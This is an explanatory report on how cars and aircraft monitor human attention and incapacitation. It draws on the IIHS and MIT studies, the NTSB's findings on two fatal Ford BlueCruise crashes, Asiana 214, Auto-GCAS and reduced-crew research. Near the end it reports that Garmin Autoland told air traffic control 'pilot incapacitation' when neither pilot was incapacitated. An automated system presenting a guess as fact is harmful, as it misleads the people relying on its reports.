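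The official test is also fairly easy. At least one test driver looks at a series of points, such as their knees, the glove box and the infotainment screen, and waits for the warning each time. By default, the driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair, so the test would not reveal the extra errors the system may make when drivers wear glasses. Manufacturers must separately submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population.

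A manufacturer may let the distraction warning switch itself off while partial automation is controlling both steering and speed, as long as that system has an "appropriate" driver monitor of its own. The annexes don't define "appropriate". The 3.5-second limit therefore does not necessarily apply when the driver has the most freedom to look away.

### What drivers learn from the warnings

A warning can change what drivers do without making them more attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab found signs of this.

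In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a short time, it showed an icon, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts became more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

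The participants drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. If drivers took a warning to mean that their hands were off the wheel, it was wrong about half the time.

Drivers quickly learned how to keep reminders from escalating. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Around the reminders, however, drivers spent more of their time looking away from the road, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel, so the fall in escalations alone could give a misleading picture of their attentiveness. The longer they used the system, the sooner they let go of the wheel again after a reminder.

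The drivers were responding correctly to the car's message, which was to turn the wheel slightly, and so they learned to do that. The sensor could not detect whether they were watching the traffic, and the message did not include the fact that watching the traffic was what mattered. IIHS president David Harkey similarly said that people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

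With only 14 participants, a few people can have a large effect on the results. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of these ended with the driver losing access to Autopilot, and one person accounted for 12 of those. The increase in initial reminders and the behaviour around them are better evidence of a general pattern than the lockouts.

In the other study, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the car's Pilot Assist system than without it. Volvo updated the software during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of their month than in the first. The third group, which had improved attention reminders, showed no such increase, but throughout the month its members were distracted for more than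 30% of the time they used the system.

The researchers also recruited the third group differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways. Because the groups differed in more than their software, the third group's results don't show that better reminders failed. Drivers also decide when to turn on partial automation and may do so when the road seems easy, so some of the extra distraction could come from the driving conditions. The distraction is still worrying because the driver's main remaining task under partial automation is to watch the road.

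### The safeguard ratings

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of how well partial automation guards against misuse. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table shows seven of the 14.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good |
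| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Engineers tested the monitoring by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face and having the driver look down. They also checked whether the car noticed that her hands were off the wheel. In hands-free systems, they had her hold a foam block about the size of a phone. No system passed every test. The two Ford systems came closest. Both responded at once when the engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, but neither detected that her hands were busy with something else.

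To earn good marks on reminders, a car had to give two types of alert, such as a sound and a visible message, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. It also had to add a third type or begin an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. Lexus Teammate began its alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing after 16. Seven systems did not give two types of alert within 15 seconds.

These ratings describe older products. The Tesla software, for example, predates a December 2023 recall that changed how Autopilot checks on drivers. The online IIHS ratings table still listed the same 14 systems with the same results in January 2026, so it provides little information about newer software.

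Besides monitoring, the overall ratings cover emergency procedures, lane changes and whether the driver can use the automation with automatic emergency braking switched off. The last criterion helps to explain how BlueCruise could have the best monitoring score in the group and still be rated poor overall. The NTSB later wrote that IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, which is fair for monitoring and reminders but not for the overall rating.

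### San Antonio: a monitor that reset too easily

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds.

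BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column to track where the driver was looking. If he looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the system gave an alert. If he still did not look back, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually braked. But looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds restarted the 5-second count.

The system alerted the driver with a chime and a message 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. The monitor also stored where he looked during the last 5 seconds. The distances in the table assume a constant speed of 74.7 mph.

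| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Infotainment screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Infotainment screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Infotainment screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 7 m |

He spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, where the car was showing directions to a charging station. Yet the monitor rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because he never looked away for close to 5 seconds at a time.

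The monitor measured his gaze well enough to reconstruct the table, but the rule that turned gaze into a state estimate was too lenient. A dashboard that displayed "attentive" would have falsely reassured him. Showing the underlying measurements might have been more useful, such as how long he had looked away over the past half minute. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

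The driver later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have been protecting himself, but people can also misjudge their own attention, which is Lyons's basic reason for wanting machines to tell them about it. The two alerts did not correct this driver's impression.

The European minimum might not have required a further warning either. Under the European rule, manufacturers must disregard very brief looks out of the low zone, but they can set the threshold as low as 0.05 seconds. At that threshold, each of the driver's looks at the road would have restarted the count, and none of the recorded looks at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. A stricter manufacturer might disregard looks shorter than half a second. Even then, if the screen was in the low zone and the count had started 5 seconds before impact, the warning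 would have been due with 1.5 seconds and about 50 metres left, too late to stop.

Euro NCAP's standard addresses this pattern more directly. It limits looking away to a total of 10 seconds within half a minute, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver's total was well over 10 seconds, so a monitor built to this standard would probably have warned him sooner, unless he looked at the road for 2 seconds during the part of that half minute that has no detailed record.

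### Philadelphia: eyes on the road, or on a phone?

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a highway in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one. Two men died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated that its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit.

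As reported, the monitor classified the driver's gaze as on the road, directed at the windscreen, throughout the last 5 seconds before impact, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. The evidence that she was using a phone is strong but not conclusive. A camera image from 2 seconds before impact shows her left hand around the lower edge of a dark object. The NTSB judged that the object resembled a phone and that she was probably using it. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

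In November 2024, the investigators tested whether the monitor could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. They sat a man in a stationary Mach-E, matched his position to hers and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the monitor recorded him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments.

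The difference arises because a phone held there is in the driver's view of the road, so her eyes point in almost the same direction whether she is reading the screen or watching the traffic beyond it. The camera is on the steering column, facing her, so it cannot see what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

The European minimum would not have caught this. The low zone leaves out the windscreen and a margin of 10° around it, as seen from the driver's eyes. The investigators measured 36 inches (91 cm) to the lower edge of Ford's windscreen zone, and at that distance 10° is about 16 cm. A phone that overlaps the view of the road is inside the excluded area, so the rule would not require a warning however long the driver looked at it. If the rule covered that area, a monitor that used only gaze direction would also warn drivers who were watching the road, so the car has to detect the phone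 or the hands holding it.

| | Ford's monitor in these cars | European minimum | Euro NCAP's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, in the low zone only | Alert after 3 to 4 s |
| Many short looks away | Not counted together | No requirement to count them together | Distracted after 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Phone in the line of sight | Read as eyes on the road | No requirement to detect it | Tests include phones held at the wheel |

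Even Euro NCAP's tests may not match the Philadelphia case exactly. According to the NTSB, the tests include a phone held between 9 and 11 o'clock or between 1 and 3 o'clock on the steering wheel. The investigators reported that the object in Philadelphia was at the top of the wheel, between those two regions.

The driver had received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash, and the system recorded her eyes as back on the road 3 seconds later. In the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, neither driver's alerts escalated, so both seem to have done what the monitor required, although the headline of Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* described them as likely "ignoring warnings". In Philadelphia, the system may have recorded the driver's eyes as on the road after the alert because she had moved her phone higher. The NTSB thought she was probably holding it in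 a way that avoided alerts, much as the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy a sensor in the steering wheel.

The monitor was also not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature that checked the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it worked only when she was steering. In hands-free mode, the monitor judged her attentive based only on whether her gaze pointed at the windscreen.

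### What had Ford told drivers about stationary vehicles?

Neither driver could count on the car to stop for a stationary vehicle at that speed. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford explained that at long range the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that sudden, needless braking would endanger the traffic behind.

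This is a reasonable argument for the design, but not for failing to disclose it. The manual warned that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention that it ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

The manual's account of automatic emergency braking was even less clear. It described the system as able to detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though less well at night and in some other conditions. A driver who had read the whole manual could reasonably have expected more of the system than Ford did. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of sensors to identify a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes.

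NTSB vice chair Michael Graham complained at the hearing that carmakers disclose their systems' trouble with stationary objects only in manuals that many people don't read in full, according to the Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The investigation found that even Ford's manual did not clearly disclose this limit.

Records from the car in the Philadelphia crash show that hands-free mode was active and that the car issued no request for the driver to take control before the impact. Its combined radar and camera system registered the stationary car only 0.4 seconds beforehand, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking needs 5, so it had no specific hazard to report until it was too late. But the car always measured its own speed accurately, so it could have displayed a message such as "Cruise control will not slow for stopped vehicles above 65 mph" whenever that applied,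 without detecting anything ahead.

It is uncertain whether such a message would have prevented either crash. The San Antonio driver barely looked at the road; he did not see the Honda and decide to let the car handle it. Knowing about the limit might have made him look more often. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gaps it found in the manual, or with its statement that it could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car.

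The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed the driver's speed and alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened. It criticised Ford for letting the automation run so far above the speed limit. Better monitoring was therefore one of several changes that might have helped.

Ford stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*) and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Its statement does not address the NTSB's main criticism of the monitor, that it did not effectively counter distraction even when it worked as designed.

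### Oversight in the United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitors. The agency that could write one is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety rules and investigates defects. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a standard with SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that the agency could develop a standard alone. NHTSA presented some early research results in November 2025.

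In March 2026, the NTSB replaced its earlier requests with a more specific one. It asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have driver monitors that warn when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts often enough to keep the driver's eyes from straying for long. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. Shepardson reported that board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance. According to WardsAuto, NHTSA's defects office had also opened an investigation after the crashes.

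Progress on detecting impaired drivers has been slow too. A 2021 law gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue a rule requiring technology against impaired driving in all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but it missed the deadline. When the NTSB published its findings, NHTSA expected to finish analysing the comments by November 2026 and had given no date for a rule.

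Tesla has drawn the most attention from regulators and politicians. In 2023, it recalled about 2 million vehicles to better ensure that drivers pay attention while using Autopilot. On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary for further action, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or when drivers use hats or sunglasses to defeat it.

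The videos cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, either the monitor failed to recognise a sleeping driver or its warnings failed to wake one. The first fault calls for better detection, and the second for stronger alerts or a car that stops sooner.

NHTSA's two open investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is still partial automation despite its name, focus more on what the car tells drivers about itself. One covers 3.2 million vehicles and examines whether the software recognises when fog, dust or sun glare has impaired its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 after finding evidence of crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

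The other investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Regulators said many drivers in accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla replies that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That general instruction may be clear, but it does not tell drivers when the cameras can no longer see properly.

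Outsiders often cannot find out what a car told its driver before a crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November on three more deadly crashes in which federal filings listed one of Tesla's systems as active. The public versions of such filings are redacted, and a record that a system was active does not show whether it caused the crash or had warned the driver.

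Even investigators may find no record of a warning, because US rules do not require cars to store one. The NTSB learned about the alerts in San Antonio and Philadelphia only because Ford had chosen to record them and helped to retrieve the data. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a planned step towards requiring such records. The NTSB has since asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to record their alerts to drivers and any faults in the driver monitor.

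## How are the two used in aviation?

Airliners give pilots far more information about the automation than cars give drivers, but very little about the pilots. Much of the information about the automation concerns its mode, the setting that determines its goal, such as holding an altitude or a chosen speed. In a modern airliner, the autopilot steers and the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust, and each has several modes. A strip on each pilot's main display shows the active modes as short labels.

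Pilots may miss a mode change, because the automation sometimes switches to a mode that nobody selected. They may also read the mode label correctly but misunderstand what it means for the flight.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall short of a runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how the aircraft was too high and the pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, switched off automatic speed control without realising it while trying to descend faster.

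| What the crew did | What the automation did |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change speed" | It began to climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel |
| He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed |
| He lowered the nose to descend | The autothrottle stayed in HOLD, with the engines at idle |
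| The crew switched the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, off at different moments | The autothrottle still stayed in HOLD. Had both been off together, it would have gone back to controlling speed |

The pilot, the instructor beside him and a third pilot who was observing all missed the change to HOLD. At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, so a glance at it would have been reassuring even though it was still falling. At its rate of descent, the aircraft was only 25 seconds from the ground. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was at 110 knots. He added thrust, but it was too late to climb away.

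Noticing the label might not have been enough. Jacobsen reports in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* that the pilot told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working". In an article published by Informa Markets, a participant in the investigation recalled that the instructor who taught the captain's ground class had not understood this detail either. Four years after the crash, the same writer asked a 777 captain whether the autothrottle would "wake up" from HOLD at idle thrust, and the captain got it wrong.

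The label showed the automation's current state, the first level in Chen and colleagues' model, but not that nothing was protecting the aircraft's speed as a result. A message such as "speed not controlled" would have needed no new sensor. Three pilots overlooked the existing label, though, so they might have missed this message too unless it attracted their attention. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruise. The NTSB suggested that an alert for the approach might need to account for altitude and engine response time.

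The NTSB put the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach first among the causes. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and inadequate explanations in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain speed even in HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the findings. The two positions are compatible, since the NTSB also wanted a simpler design as well as better training. Some of the system's instructors misunderstood it, which makes training a weak remedy.

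Crew fatigue was another contributing factor. The pilots had plenty of instruments showing the aircraft's state, but had to judge their own tiredness themselves.

### A landing planner that explains its advice

Pilots have long had questions about their flight computers, such as why the automation just did something or what it will do next. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, used a NASA program to test whether answering such questions changes how much pilots trust automation. They wrote the report for Lyons's branch of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

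The program, the Emergency Landing Planner, recommends a runway and a route to it when an aircraft has to divert. It estimates the risk of each stage of the flight from factors such as weather, terrain and damage to the aircraft. In an earlier simulator study, it generally helped pilots make faster and better decisions in very poor weather. But many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and winds, and those who chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash. Ho and colleagues suspected that these pilots would have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

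Twelve commercial pilots received three versions of the planner's advice. The first gave only the recommendation and basic facts, the second added a number for the risk, and the third also gave the reasons behind the number. The pilots' trust depended on which version they saw.

Lyons was a co-author of a more realistic follow-up. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, put 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station, from which they had to divert six aircraft at a time under time pressure. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flight experience. The planner again had three versions:

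- **Baseline:** the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
- **Value:** the same, plus the probability of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%. The alternative was usually a second try, not a crash.
- **Logic:** the same again, plus the reasons, such as conditions along the route or on the runway.

Pilots could look up all the underlying data in every version, so the experiment tested the effect of explaining the advice, not of giving pilots more facts. Each pilot handled six scenarios, two with each version, and diverted six aircraft in each scenario. That makes 36 diversions per pilot and 432 in all, or 144 for each version. In every scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with an 80–100% probability of success, while the best option for the other three had a probability of only 40–65%.

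After using each version, pilots rated seven statements about trust on a seven-point scale. The software also recorded whether they checked the data behind the advice, explored other airports and followed the advice. When the planner gave more explanation, pilots trusted it more, checked the data and explored other airports less, and followed its advice more often. They checked and explored more when the risk was high, which is a sensible use of limited time.

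These results show that explanations increase reliance, but not that they improve calibration. The recommended runway was always the best one by the planner's own calculation, so a pilot who accepted everything would have looked like a perfect user. A test of calibration would need a planner that is sometimes wrong, like the one in Mercado's experiment on unmanned vehicles. A pilot who checks less because the reasons sound convincing saves time when the planner is right, but is more likely to accept a bad recommendation when it has missed something.

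Explanations may also come at a bad time. Zhang (2022) tried two prototype aids for diversions, one that drew pilots' attention to relevant data and one that ranked the options. Pilots wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy, and did not want to use explanations to decide how far to trust it during an emergency. An aid that offers unobtrusive hints throughout the flight may serve them better, because they would already understand the situation when they had to decide.

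### Auto-GCAS: a rescue that needs no state estimate

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force installed it on its F-16s. It repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up hard.
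3. It checks whether that escape path would clear the terrain by a safety margin.
4. If the path is about to run out of room, the system takes over and flies it. Then it returns control to the pilot.

Because the system predicts the escape as well as the danger, it can wait to act until almost the last moment when the escape still works. Fighter pilots have good reason to want this delay because they fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A jet diving at 30° at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If the system acted five seconds earlier than necessary, it would take away 500 metres of height that the pilot might need for an attack.

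Waiting also makes false alarms rare, because a pilot who is in control will normally have pulled up by then. Before the system acts, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other and meet at the moment it acts. They let the pilot anticipate the manoeuvre and, if she can, pull up first.

Pilots did not welcome the system at first. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes "fierce resistance" during the system's development, which began by 1983. The slides date from 2017 and list four confirmed saves by then. According to them, trust grew through interviews with pilots, transparent design and repeated improvements. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not activating needlessly, on escape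 manoeuvres similar to the pilots' own, and on training that let them verify the system's reliability.

Test pilots are an unusual group, so researchers then studied pilots in operational units. The sample for 2015 to 2018 was about 500 F-16 pilots, according to a presentation to the National Academies. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews from the first year. Pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives. The interviews also suggested that the chevrons on the display could change how pilots flew. This would be a problem if a pilot routinely used the chevrons to judge how low she could fly, because the system is meant as a last resort.

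Auto-GCAS can save a pilot who has passed out in a hard turn, even though it measures nothing about her. A machine that steps in for people who can't act usually has to judge whether they can. Auto-GCAS doesn't have to, because any pilot who is dangerously close to the ground and hasn't pulled up needs the same help, whether she is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

This only works when the aircraft's path shows the danger. A pilot who passes out in level flight gets no help until the aircraft starts heading for the ground. The system also offers no robot-of-human transparency. A pilot who woke up after a rescue would know the jet had pulled up, but the system could not tell her she had been unconscious.

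### Detecting a pilot who has stopped coping

The way an airliner flies in cruise reveals little about its pilot's condition, because the autopilot flies just as well when she is asleep. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues wrote *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (2024) for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator. It reviews the ways a machine might detect that a pilot is incapacitated.

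| What the system checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the controls | Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor | A pilot may have nothing to do for long periods in cruise |
| Eyes | A camera that measures eyelid closure | Sunglasses, changing light and drooping eyelids |
| Heartbeat | Chest electrodes, a wristband or sensors in the seat | Movement and even talking can disturb the signal |
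| Response to a prompt | The "dead man's switch" on trains | People can respond out of habit, and a collapsed driver may keep a pedal pressed down |

Boeing's system monitors switches and the radio. If the pilots touch none of them for a set time, it displays "PILOT RESPONSE". This prompts the pilots to react but doesn't tell them how alert the system thinks they are, because the system makes no such estimate. The message also does not appear below 20,000 feet, so it could not have helped Asiana's tired crew on their approach. Airbus worked on a similar monitor in the early 2000s. In a study of 28 flights, researchers could not reliably detect fatigue from the pilots' use of the controls alone and suggested adding eye movements.

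These systems have to perform as well as another pilot. In a 1971 study, pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice, averaging a minute and a half. A colleague can see sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical action, and then ask a question. Under one common rule, a pilot should strongly suspect a problem if a colleague doesn't respond properly to two spoken messages.

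Estimates of how often pilots become incapacitated depend heavily on the definition. Medical studies put the rate at up to one case every 2.2 million flight hours. Answers from 6,300 pilots surveyed by Rutten and colleagues imply that a pilot takes over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 10,000 hours, more than 200 times as often. The pilots volunteered, answered from memory and may have counted colleagues who were asleep. They mentioned fatigue most, in 39% of the answers that described a type of incapacitation.

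The difference affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose a monitor gave one false alarm every 1,000 flight hours. Over a million hours, it would give 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct alarm for a medical emergency. If it monitored fatigue instead, a much larger share of its alarms would be correct because fatigue is common. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but delay correct ones. Rutten and colleagues warn that a pilot might have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the software could reliably report it.

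The survey also suggests that pilots may miss signs of their own impairment, which is a reason to tell them what a monitor has found. Most respondents had experienced sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that can follow waking. In a sample of answers that described symptoms, abnormal or incoherent responses made up 25% of the symptoms pilots had noticed in colleagues but only 3% of those they had noticed in themselves. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense because people who aren't thinking clearly are less able to notice it.

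### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot cannot. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. A person on board can start it, or it can start by itself, for example when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing near Denver. The aircraft, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air, had left Aspen with two pilots on board when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that this happened at 23,000 feet and that Autoland started automatically. Both pilots were conscious. After some initial confusion, they chose to leave Autoland on and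 monitor it because the flying conditions were complex.

Autoland's radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The aircraft's operator later said that neither pilot had been incapacitated. Autoland flew the aircraft safely but gave air traffic controllers false information about its crew.

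The automatic start was still a reasonable precaution, because people can lose consciousness within minutes at that height without extra oxygen, and waiting for proof might take too long. The message was less defensible, because it presented a possibility as a fact. "Cabin pressure lost, condition of crew unknown" would have given the controllers the same reason to clear the way. The error did little harm here, but it could do more if controllers stopped trying to contact pilots who were able to answer.

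The event shows that Autoland can complete a landing outside a test programme. It is weaker evidence of how well the system recognises an incapacitated pilot, since there wasn't one, or of how it would perform if nobody on board could intervene.

### Can a monitor replace the second pilot?

Aircraft manufacturers want regulators to allow one pilot to fly a large airliner during cruise while the other sleeps, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. A monitor would have to detect if the pilot on duty collapsed or fell asleep, and wake the other while the autopilot flew the plane. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

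EASA commissioned research on whether reduced-crew flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The report gives the researchers' own views, but EASA reached the same conclusion for current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency had already decided to concentrate on new cockpit technology first. In January 2025, it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

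Pilot monitoring was one of three main obstacles. The sensors were slower and less accurate than a co-pilot, especially at detecting partial incapacitation. Pilots were least likely to accept the most accurate sensors, such as electrodes. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. The simulator trials showed the need for a good monitor, as 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

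The second obstacle was the loss of cross-checking. In one trial, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Even a perfect alertness monitor would not have caught this, because the pilot was awake and working.

The third was sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake and put on a mask almost at once. Pilots also tend to overestimate how well they perform after waking. This is perhaps the best case in aviation for robot-of-human transparency, because an estimate of the woken pilot's alertness could help both pilots decide who should fly. But the estimate would have to be more reliable than the monitors the researchers examined.

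The more dangerous a missed incapacitation is, the more reliable a monitor must be. In 2024, Rutten, Roelen and colleagues classed a missed incapacitation as a "major" failure, which is allowed no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The survey implied that pilots take over from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once every 1,667 hours. If that is right, a monitor would have to catch about 59 of every 60 cases. Simons (2025) argued that a sudden loss of consciousness might be "catastrophic" because the other pilot might not be able to wake her colleague. The standard would then be much stricter, since aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable.

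The research does not prove that flying with one pilot awake is unsafe. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could test them. In one simulator comparison, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. However, few crews took part, and the pilot who had rested was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

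Pilots' unions took the findings as confirmation. ALPA (2025), the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, said that two pilots mean "two layers of protection" and pointed to the risk of fatigue between 2 and 6 a.m. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, went further than the researchers. It told the UN aviation agency's assembly that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, and doubted that the new risks could ever be managed well enough. But a pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* acknowledged that the research was "not a final verdict".

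Neither side is neutral, since unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft. But the financial case is weaker than the dispute might suggest. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

### Why the cockpit is unlike the car

Airline pilots keep training throughout their careers, as Inagaki pointed out, so an airline can teach them what a warning means before they need it. Training has limits, as the Asiana 214 crash showed, but an airline can correct a misunderstanding in its next course. Carmakers have no comparable way to reach everyone who drives their cars.

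The second pilot provides something close to robot-of-human transparency without a machine. She can tell her colleague that he looks tired, hear his answer and take over if necessary. Most drivers have nobody trained to do this, so a driver monitor has no human backup when it is wrong. A good monitor is therefore more valuable in a car than in a cockpit, even though the technology is no more reliable.

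Pilots also have more time than drivers, at least in cruise. A pilot takes a minute and a half on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, which is usually acceptable when the autopilot is working and the aircraft is far above the ground. A car at 120 km/h travels 3 kilometres in that time. Unlike an aircraft, it can stop at the roadside, but it may have only seconds to detect that it needs to. Pilots have similarly little time near the ground, where Asiana's crew had 25 seconds and Auto-GCAS has to act without waiting for the pilot's approval.

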